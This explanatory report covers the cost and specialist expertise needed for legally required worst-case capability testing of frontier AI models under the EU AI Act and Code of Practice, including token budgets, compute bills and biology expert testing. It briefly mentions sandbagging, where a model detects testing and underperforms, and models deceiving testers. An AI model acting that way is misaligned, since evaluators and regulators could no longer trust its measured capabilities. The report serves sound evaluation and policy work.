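# The cost and expertise of legally required worst-case capability testing of frontier AI models

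## What is worst-case elicitation, and what could a law require of it?

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show the most it can do on a task, through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. Worst-case elicitation, or adversarial elicitation, tries to match what a determined and well-resourced misuser could get from the model. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models do some of this work when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results matter because some rules set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which legal or company duties begin, such as tighter security or limits on release. Since August 2026, regulators in the European Union have been able to enforce a law that requires this kind of testing. It is less clear how much effort the law requires, and the work is expensive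 because it takes computing time, specialists who are hard to hire, and facilities secure enough for dangerous work.

### Why a test result is only a lower bound

Suppose a tester gives a model a hundred hacking tasks and the model completes thirty. The tester now knows that the model can complete at least thirty, but knows much less about the other seventy. The model may lack the ability to complete them. It may also have failed because the instructions were poor, a tool was missing, or its developer had trained it to refuse.

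The elicitation gap is G = S* − S, where S is the model's measured score and S* is the score it would reach under the best possible elicitation. The gap is never negative if the measured score is genuine. A model can score above its real ability if it saw the answers during training or exploits a fault in the scoring, so a careful tester has to rule out both. Nobody can observe S* directly, but if more elicitation work raises the score, the gap was at least as large as the rise. A failure to raise the score is some evidence that the gap is small, though the next technique might still succeed.

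The cheapest way to narrow the gap is prompting, which means rewording the task, adding worked examples or trying again. Trying again helps a misuser who can recognise a correct answer, because they need only one. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

The next step is scaffolding, software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can run a command, read the error message and try something else. This work uses tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes, so the tester must set a token budget, which is the most the model may use on one task. Plotting the score against the budget gives a capability curve. A larger budget would probably add little once the curve has gone flat, but if the curve is still rising at the largest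 budget tested, the final score mostly reflects the tester's decision to stop there.

Testing a model that refuses dangerous requests measures its safeguards together with its abilities, and a misuser may find a way around the safeguards. Testers therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They can also use malicious fine-tuning, which means training the model further to find out how dangerous a misuser could make it. This is most relevant to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, because a misuser can do the same thing. Retraining may also help against sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and underperforms.

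All of these tests measure the model on its own or with software. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, which is closer to what worries a regulator but requires human participants. The developer's staff or an independent evaluator, a tester from outside the company, can run either kind of test.

### Two ways to write the rule

A model can score below a threshold T and still have an ability above it, so a lawmaker who wants duties to begin at T has to address the gap between score and ability. A worst-case rule requires testers to shrink that gap by eliciting as hard as a misuser would before the score is compared with T.

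A buffer rule allows a lighter test but adds a margin below the capability threshold, and a model that scores within that margin is treated as having crossed the threshold. If the buffer has width B, duties begin once S reaches T − B. This is reliable only if the elicitation gap G is no wider than B. In that case, any model that scores below T − B has S* = S + G below T, so the rule misses no dangerous model. If the gap is wider than B, a dangerous model could score below T − B and avoid the duties.

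Suppose the threshold is 60, the buffer is 20, and a light test gives a score of 45. The buffer rule treats the model as dangerous because 45 plus 20 exceeds 60. If a full worst-case effort would have found 52, the developer pays for safeguards that the threshold didn't require. If it would have found 70, both rules give the same result, and the buffer rule costs less to apply. A buffer therefore moves the cost of uncertainty from the testing budget to the safeguards, and lawmakers still face the difficult empirical problem of how wide the buffer must be.

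### The EU's law and its voluntary Code

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps). *Article 55* requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It does not specify hours, headcount or budget, and it does not mention elicitation.

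The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an unofficial online copy of the part that covers dangerous capabilities. The chairs wrote in an accompanying statement that they had drafted this part assuming its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

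The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Departing from the Code therefore does not automatically break the law, but it makes compliance harder to demonstrate. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that on 1 August 2025 the Commission gave its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Article 55. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Google, Microsoft,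 OpenAI and Mistral AI among the first signatories. Meta declined to sign but is still bound by the Act.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission body in charge of general-purpose models, can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

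The Commission sent formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security and independent external evaluation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that this set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and included guidelines on how to carry out external evaluations, as reported in Polish by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Such requests are a preliminary tool, and they do not settle how much effort a company should have put into its testing.

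### What the Code requires of testers

Three provisions of the Code are relevant to that question. Appendix 3.2, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute copy, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Signatories must use techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers. Its examples are similar to the methods listed above: adapting computing time, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to the risk scenario and the way people are likely to use the model, for example by giving it the tools that customers will connect to it.

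Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers resources for evaluation. Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the field in question, and the Code gives indicative qualifications: a PhD or equivalent research record, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. They must have adequate access to the model, including a helpful-only version if one exists. The Code's one firm number is for time. Teams must have "at least 20 business days" for most risks and methods, to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. Computing budgets need only be "adequate", which includes enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Engineers must be available to find software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower a score. External evaluators must also receive adequate resources, although the Code eases requirements for small firms and for models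 similar to ones already assessed.

Neither appendix gives a figure in euros. A signatory can check whether its testers had twenty days, but whether their computing was "adequate" depends on the model, the task and whether measured capability is still rising when the budget runs out.

Measure 4.1 concerns what a company does with the results. Signatories must define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. These tiers are the capability thresholds of the EU system, and the companies set them, not the Act. When a signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that accounts for "under-elicitation of model evaluations", improvements in the model after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. A buffer on a test score is one natural way to satisfy the measure, though the measure describes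 something broader.

The Code therefore imposes both designs. A signatory must use state-of-the-art elicitation and then add a safety margin, because even excellent elicitation leaves some gap. Companies preparing to comply appear to read the text the same way. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample compliance document on the website of the evaluation organisation METR, includes both state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins.

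The Code gives signatories little room to test less and add a larger margin instead. Measure 1.2 permits lighter tests, exempt from Appendix 3, at intervals during a model's life, but these provide warning between full assessments and do not replace them. Appendix 3.5 lets a company that searched for a qualified external evaluator and found none proceed, provided it takes the extra uncertainty into account. The most promising passage for a margin is in the recitals, the introductory principles, where signatories recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, except where a simpler method is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out". A light test that places a model very far below a tier might qualify, but this demanding standard offers little help to a developer whose model scores anywhere near the tier's threshold.

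### How hard is hard enough?

Behind these provisions lie three different standards of effort, and they can give very different bills.

The most demanding standard would require testers to match the strongest conceivable attacker, which in practice is a state. A state can assign weapons scientists to the problem, draw on classified data and retrain a stolen or downloaded model for as long as it likes. There is a good argument that testers may be unable to match this however much they spend, because they lack the secret knowledge and the time. If so, nobody could comply with a law that required it. Protection against states would have to come from other measures, such as a safety margin or security strong enough to keep them from obtaining the model.

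A second standard is to match the relevant misuser, the person or group in the scenario being tested. Appendix 3.2 sets this as a minimum. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, holds that outdoing the likely attacker is probably too conservative. This view has some merit, because if testers use far more skill than any plausible misuser has, a model can cross a threshold because of an ability that no such person would ever draw out. But the view depends on knowing who the likely attacker is, and on that attacker staying as weak as the tester supposed. A model may stay in use for years while methods spread, and an attacker who was unlikely to succeed at release may find better tools later.

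The Code leaves each signatory to describe, in its own risk scenarios, the misuser whom testers must match, so a company that assumes a weaker attacker has less testing to do. The glossary does define one adversary concretely, as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million for a single operation. That definition applies to the rules on protecting models from theft, not to elicitation, but it shows that drafters can quantify an attacker's resources. Compared with several months, the twenty-day figure also looks a little short, though testers start with advantages, such as a helpful-only model, that an outsider must work for.

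The third standard, current best practice, compares a developer's testing with that of other developers instead of with what an attacker could do. Compliance is comparatively easy to check, because one can read what the others publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported methods of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, with Appendix 3.2. One entry notes flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a comparison cannot establish that the common practice is good enough, since stopping tests early would count as best practice if every developer did it.

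The Code's glossary seems to address this problem. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". So a signatory cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are no better, and a technique from a university laboratory might raise the standard before any company has adopted it. But this definition applies only to the Code. Article 55 of the Act uses "state of the art" without defining it, and a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that there it means only what leading firms ordinarily do. Even for signatories, the forefront is hard to identify, because laboratories don't publish all of their elicitation methods and a technique that works on one model may do little for another.

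### Why the duty grows more costly

The cost of meeting a duty tied to the state of the art is not fixed. When somebody shows that a new scaffold or a longer run draws out more ability, the old test stops being state of the art, even if the model hasn't changed. Better models also require longer tests. A stronger model can keep making progress with extra tokens that would be wasted on a weak model that gets stuck early, so its capability curve flattens later and a credible test has to run longer. Virkkunen said in the TVN24 report that models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult and took expertise and time.

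A developer may also have to pay for testing again after release. Measure 7.6 of the Code requires signatories to update their report to the AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one example. The update must rest on a full risk assessment, but the company need not repeat the parts that are still sound. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. When evaluation methods improve, a developer with several models on the market may have to pay to apply the same advance to several of them.

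The AI Office is still working out what it expects. It has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside testers (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). The Commission is also seeking expert advice on "embedded" evaluations, roughly those in which outsiders work inside the developer (*Call for participants*).

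Testing costs can also fall, because computing gets cheaper and a scaffold that took months to build can be reused for the next model. The Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and it counts a more efficient method with equal or better safety results as an advance in the state of the art. These savings make it cheaper to repeat last year's test, but they make compliance cheaper only if the standard rises more slowly than costs fall, which neither the Act nor the Code ensures. Under a buffer rule, the buffer also has to widen as worst-case methods improve, because the same light test falls further short of them.

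## How much computing power does a credible test use?

The EU's Code of Practice calls for an "adequate" computing budget but doesn't specify an amount. When a model works through a task with tools, most of the computing is used to process tokens, so the cost depends on how many tokens an attempt needs before extra ones stop helping. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its 2026 experiments suggest that a credible hacking test needs tens of millions of tokens per attempt, and that week-long tasks may need far more.

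### One long attempt or many short ones

Testers can draw a capability curve without repeating the test at every budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind many of AISI's results, gave each attempt a large budget and recorded the token count at which the model first succeeded. On pass-or-fail tasks, the score at any smaller budget t is then

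S(t) = (attempts that succeed within t tokens) ÷ (all attempts).

Suppose a model makes five attempts. Three succeed, after 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens, and two fail. The score is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million.

A curve drawn this way can never fall, because a success still counts if the model later replaces its right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The curve therefore shows results for a user who can recognise a correct answer. METR (2026) adds that the score partway through a long run may differ from the score of a short run. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may plan differently from one told it has 5 million, though METR says it is unclear how large this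 effect is.

A tester can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. A long attempt gives the model time to explore and fix its mistakes, while a fresh start helps when an early mistake has ruined the attempt. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens between one, two, five or ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions, ten short attempts solved 61% of tasks, compared with 42% for one long attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to fix real software, ten attempts solved 70% and one solved 67%. Ten attempts did better on that benchmark only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because each attempt needed many tokens to make progress.

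Newer models gained less from restarting. On the FrontierMath problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, so a tester can't replace long attempts with many short ones. A credible test of long tasks needs attempts that are long enough, and enough of them to catch occasional successes. The computing power required is roughly the amount used per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts.

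### What AISI found

AISI's main evidence comes from 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a prepared system or crack code to find a hidden string. Each model made five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The scaffold summarised earlier work when the model's working memory filled up, and it told the model whether a submitted answer was correct. According to AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the tasks, or about six, only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A test with a budget below 10 million tokens would have recorded those six as beyond the models' ability.

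The 8% figure first appeared in March in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports parallel experiments by AISI and the security company Irregular. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Later gains therefore take far more tokens than earlier ones. If each doubling adds three points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 13 points. Adding another 13 would take another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens per attempt.

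AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Even these budgets were too small to find the models' limits. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five models tested on The Last Ones at its cap of up to 100 million. The other two had stopped improving, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A regulator who adopted 50 million tokens as the standard for hacking tests would still get only a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

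Newer models used fewer tokens on some tasks, but McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. A low token cap therefore hides more of a newer model's ability than an older one's. It can also shorten the measured time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

### What the power law implies for week-long tasks

To find out how token needs grow with the length of a task, AISI took 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens that any tested model had needed with the time a skilled human would take. The results fit a power law,

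N = c × hᵃ,

where N is the number of tokens, h is human time, c is a constant and the exponent a is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. With 0.7 it needs about five times as many. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and week-long work billions.

The last step of that rule seems to rise faster than the fitted exponents imply. Under those exponents, going from one hour to a 40-hour working week multiplies the tokens by between 13 and 40. A week-long task would then need a billion tokens only if an hour-long task needed 25 million or more. Applied to The Last Ones, with 30 million tokens for 20 hours, the same law gives about 50 to 60 million tokens for 40 hours. The estimates for a week's work therefore differ by a factor of nearly twenty, depending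 on the starting point.

In MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens, near the top of this range, on work that would take a human engineer weeks. A billion tokens is therefore a reasonable figure for planning, but it is not a measured average. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software. The trend also describes the fewest tokens with which any model succeeded. A tester who budgets only for that number will cut off many runs that would have succeeded with more, and will still have to pay for the runs that fail.

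### Where extra tokens did not help

HealthBench grades a model's answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget on its hard version from 16,000 to 10 million, and the average score rose by 0.3 points. All six models' scores had levelled off within the original budget. The gain was only 0.5 points even when the scaffold gave the model its score after each answer. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

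Separate attempts were much more useful on HealthBench than longer ones. When the researchers counted an answer as a success if it beat the median score, one long attempt succeeded on 50% of questions, while ten short attempts succeeded at least once on 78%. Repeating questions can therefore be worthwhile even when longer attempts don't raise scores. Short repeats also use little computing power. Ten attempts at each of 100 questions, with 16,000 tokens per attempt, use 16 million tokens in total, less than a single long attempt at a hacking task.

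Two other studies give reasons not to assume that more tokens always help. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) ran ten agents on ten hacking challenges. Average use ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million tokens per run, and the heavier users didn't reliably do better. But this compares different models, and a weak model can use many tokens without making progress, so the result is compatible with AISI's finding that the same model does better with a larger budget. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* challenges that finding more directly. It finds diminishing returns, and a plateau past some number of tokens, for models from every release period it examines. AISI's results could still fit this pattern if the plateau for hard hacking tasks lies above 50 million tokens.

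### What the tokens cost

A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each has 1,000 attempts. If each attempt can use 2.5 million tokens, the cap AISI used in earlier work on cyber tasks, the test uses up to 2.5 billion tokens. At 50 million tokens per attempt, it uses up to 50 billion. At an assumed flat price of $4 per million tokens, the maximum bill is $10,000 in the first case and $200,000 in the second. The table gives the same calculation for billion-token attempts and for two other assumed prices.

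| Budget per attempt | Tokens for 1,000 attempts | At $1 per million | At $4 per million | At $16 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 billion | $2,500 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 50 million | 50 billion | $50,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | $1 million | $4 million | $16 million |

Few testers would run 100 week-long tasks ten times each. Five such tasks with five attempts each would use 25 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at $4 per million tokens. A large developer can afford that, but 25 attempts can easily miss a rare success.

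These totals are maximums, and actual costs can be far lower because in many attempts the model succeeds or stops trying before it reaches the limit. In its March experiments, AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. A thousand attempts at the average price would cost about $10,000, a twentieth of the figure in the table. Those experiments used models from November 2025 or earlier, and a newer model may cost more per token or run for longer.

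Caching probably explains much of the difference. An agent usually resends its whole working history to the model at every step. If that history is 100,000 tokens long, a 50-million-token run is about 500 steps, and most of the tokens are text the model has already processed. Providers store this processed text and charge less to reuse it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts a cached input token as one-tenth of a fresh one.

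Output tokens, the ones the model writes, cost more than input tokens. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, according to the price list in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. If 90% of the tokens are cached input, 8% are fresh input and 2% are output, the average price is $1.35 per million. Without caching, it would be $5.40. Two testers could therefore run identical tests and report the same token count, but pay very different amounts if only one of them used caching.

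Published cost figures can be wrong if they don't account for caching correctly. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one set of 50 coding tasks from its logs and found that it was about $42, not the published $489. Whether cached tokens are counted matters less for the shape of a capability curve. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that total and uncached tokens grow roughly in proportion on long runs, so switching from one count to the other moves the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without bending it.

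A developer that tests its own model on its own hardware pays for chips and electricity but not for the profit margin included in list prices, so its cash cost may be well below the figures in the table. But chips running tests can't serve customers or train the next model, and when chips are scarce that lost use could be worth about as much as the list price. An independent evaluator has to pay the list price unless the developer provides free access.

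Token bills also leave out the computers the agent works on. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, logged 35.8 billion tokens, which cost $95,600 at list prices, or $2.67 per million with caching. It also logged 12,103 hours on H100 chips, which that bill excludes. At $2.50 an hour, the rate that Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses for its estimates, those hours would add about $30,000. Malicious fine-tuning adds further to the cost because it needs computing power for training as well as testing.

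### Two real bills

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public comparison of AI agents on coding, web navigation, science and customer service tasks. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They made 21,730 attempts, at less than $2 each. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt. The average price was $16 per million tokens, which may be overstated if other entries have the caching error that *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found.

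This bill is of little use for estimating the cost of worst-case elicitation, though it is sometimes a reference point for the cost of testing agents. AISI's cap of 50 million tokens is more than 400 times what the Leaderboard's average attempt used, and the Leaderboard covers no hacking tasks. The Leaderboard also ran each combination of model and benchmark only once, and Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would raise the cost to about $320,000. Testing a single agent costs much less, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one on eight of the benchmarks at about $800.

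Kapoor and colleagues also found that setting a model to reason harder lowered its accuracy in most of their comparisons. That setting controls how much a model thinks at each step, not how long it may keep working, but the finding is still a reason to check whether extra tokens improve results.

Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, looks more like worst-case elicitation. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. In the official run, each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was then unreleased, settled two of the 68 at a cost of roughly $20,000, and four other models settled none.

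The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all attempts, it settled five conjectures, and the total cost was over $220,000. The cheapest successes on the three additional conjectures cost $363, $405 and $617, all above the official limit. Astra settled two of these conjectures in only one of three attempts each, so the researchers needed repeated attempts as well as a larger budget. Extra spending often produced no result, though, and all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed.

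The capped run cost about $10,000 per solution and the whole effort about $44,000. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of budget, because the extra attempts varied in several ways at once and some of the money went on conjectures Astra had already settled. The capped run also had a metering error. Astra's price was unpublished, so the software applied an older model's rate, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. By that measure, the official run probably used more than $35,000 of computing. The researchers later corrected the scores by discarding any solution that had cost more than $300.

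That correction removed a disproof of the oldest conjecture in the set, which dates from 1931. Astra had found the disproof in the official run, but it cost $405, which was $105 over the limit, so the model failed the task under the rules. Excluding such a result is harmless in a mathematics contest with fixed rules, but a test for dangerous capabilities would have to report it as a success.

Later events also show that a fixed score is weak evidence of the limit of what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra may not have produced those solutions, so they don't measure how much its testers missed.

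### When may a tester stop?

The natural answer is to stop when the curve goes flat, but METR points out that this gives no answer if it never does. Testers also need to decide what counts as flat. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and ask whether the score is still rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

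If g is below 1, they call the remaining growth weak. This is a sensible way to describe a curve, but it would be a fragile legal test, because a single lucky attempt could decide whether a developer must spend another $100,000. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, or 355 attempts in total, one extra success in the last doubling gives g = 0.94 and the tester could stop, while two give g = 1.87 and the tester would have to continue.

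AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more computing. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two separate attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. This measure is closer to what a threshold test needs than an average is, because it shows whether a bigger budget reveals new abilities. But the two-success rule can exclude a rare success that a patient misuser would eventually get. AISI has not yet published a budget that other testers could adopt.

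Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless attempts. A tester can set the budget where the cost per success is lowest. This avoids waste, but worst-case elicitation has a different aim, because a misuser who badly wants one success will keep spending past that point.

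The attacker's own budget would be a better limit. An attacker with $1 million, about what the Code's rules on model theft assume, could buy 250 billion tokens at $4 per million, enough for 5,000 full attempts at a single target at 50 million tokens each. A tester has to divide its money among many tasks, so no ordinary test will match that number of attempts on one task, and some extrapolation is unavoidable.

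Testers can save money more safely by cutting repeats than by shortening attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that ends repeated runs once the estimate of a model's score is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, where a single success may matter most. The reduction would be smaller for a test that planned few repeats. The tool does not check whether each run was long enough, so a tester could get a very precise estimate of what a model does with too few tokens.

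Dropping tasks is riskier. Hugging Face reports that keeping only the tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time makes agent tests 2 to 3.5 times cheaper while preserving the ranking of agents. But this method removes the hardest tasks, and a regulator needs to know whether a model can do those rather than how it ranks.

Forecasting the results of long runs from short ones would save the most computing power, and AISI is also working on this. Suppose a model scores 20% at 2.5 million tokens, 25% at 5 million and 30% at 10 million. If each doubling continues to add five points, it will score about 42% at 50 million. The forecast uses a fifth as many tokens as the full run, but it assumes that the trend continues. It could be too high if the model's score is about to level off, or too low if the tester bases the shape of a new model's curve on older models, since newer models gain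 more from large token budgets. If no model finishes a task below 30 million tokens, shorter runs provide no basis for a forecast unless the test also records partial progress, as The Last Ones does with its 32 steps.

A mixed design would limit these risks. A tester could run 90 of the 100 tasks at 2.5 million tokens and the ten most informative ones at 50 million, with ten attempts at each. This uses at most 7.25 billion tokens, or $29,000 at $4 per million, instead of $200,000. Choosing the ten is difficult, but the tester can look for tasks where attempts at the lower limit fail because they run out of tokens, since those attempts are worth extending. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, over 90% of unsuccessful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating similar answers, but more than a third of the failures on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that models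 carry out by typing computer commands, ran out of tokens.

Outsiders can judge these decisions only if the tester publishes its computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of benchmark results, mostly from developers and public leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

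## What specialists do biology and chemistry tests need?

Tests for biological and chemical weapons risk depend on people who know the science, because a laboratory plan can read well and still fail when someone tries it. Such a plan is much harder to check than the result of one of AISI's hacking tests, where software can check whether a model found the hidden string. The more realistic biology and chemistry tests take more of the specialists' time.

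The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for frontier developers, describes several such tests. Automated question sets are quick to run but give limited insight. Uplift studies and expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, take longer but give stronger evidence. A developer can start with the automated tests and use the slower ones only if the first results fail to rule out the danger.

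### Why machine-learning staff can't replace biologists

A developer's engineers can run a biology test, but they can't reliably tell whether the model's answer would work. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model) describes errors that expert reviewers found in the model's answers, including scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had concluded. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, and others carried them forward. An engineer grading the test could therefore pass a plan that contains a fatal mistake.

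Testers who lack expertise can also make a model look weaker than it is. When Anthropic's in-house science fellows tried red-teaming, they needed their subject knowledge to write questions that drew out useful information. Automatic grading can also misjudge a model's answers. Anthropic says the grader for one DNA-design test may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that wouldn't, and the company plans to retire the test.

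Biologists also have practical knowledge that papers tend to omit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) give the examples of sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. They suggest that people may learn these skills better from a demonstration than from text.

Donoughe argues in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that this knowledge matters less than many people think. The AI group he led at SecureBio, a non-profit that builds and runs biology tests, found that scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how hard it is to write down what they know.

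An exercise described in Anthropic's system card partly supports him. Five biologists with PhDs or equivalent training worked with language-model experts for 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams from the generalist ones, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. But the specialists noticed a technical conflict that the model had missed, and even the generalists were trained biologists. Testers may therefore be able to recruit from a wider pool of biologists, but the exercise provides no evidence that they can do without biologists altogether. The biologists also had help from the language-model experts, so a testing team needs both skills.

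### Question sets and expert baselines

For a question set, experts write difficult questions and other experts check the answers. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with photographs. An essay published by METR (2026) estimates that the test cost $0.4 million, which works out to about $1,200 per question. The essay puts LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology research tasks, at $2.9 million. Neither total separates the experts' pay from other costs. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives a lower range, tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars per set, which is probably too low for the largest ones.

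Testers can reuse a finished question set on each new model for a fraction of that price. This helps explain why question sets made up about 40% of the biological risk tests in Anthropic's model reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's when Epoch AI reviewed them.

A score on these questions means little without an expert baseline, which is the score that qualified people get on the same test. Experts averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Anthropic, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Good baselines are hard to obtain because few people are qualified to answer every question. SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions, so an individual's score can rest on very few answers. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about rare specialist knowledge. The model beat every expert except one, who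 had answered only two questions.

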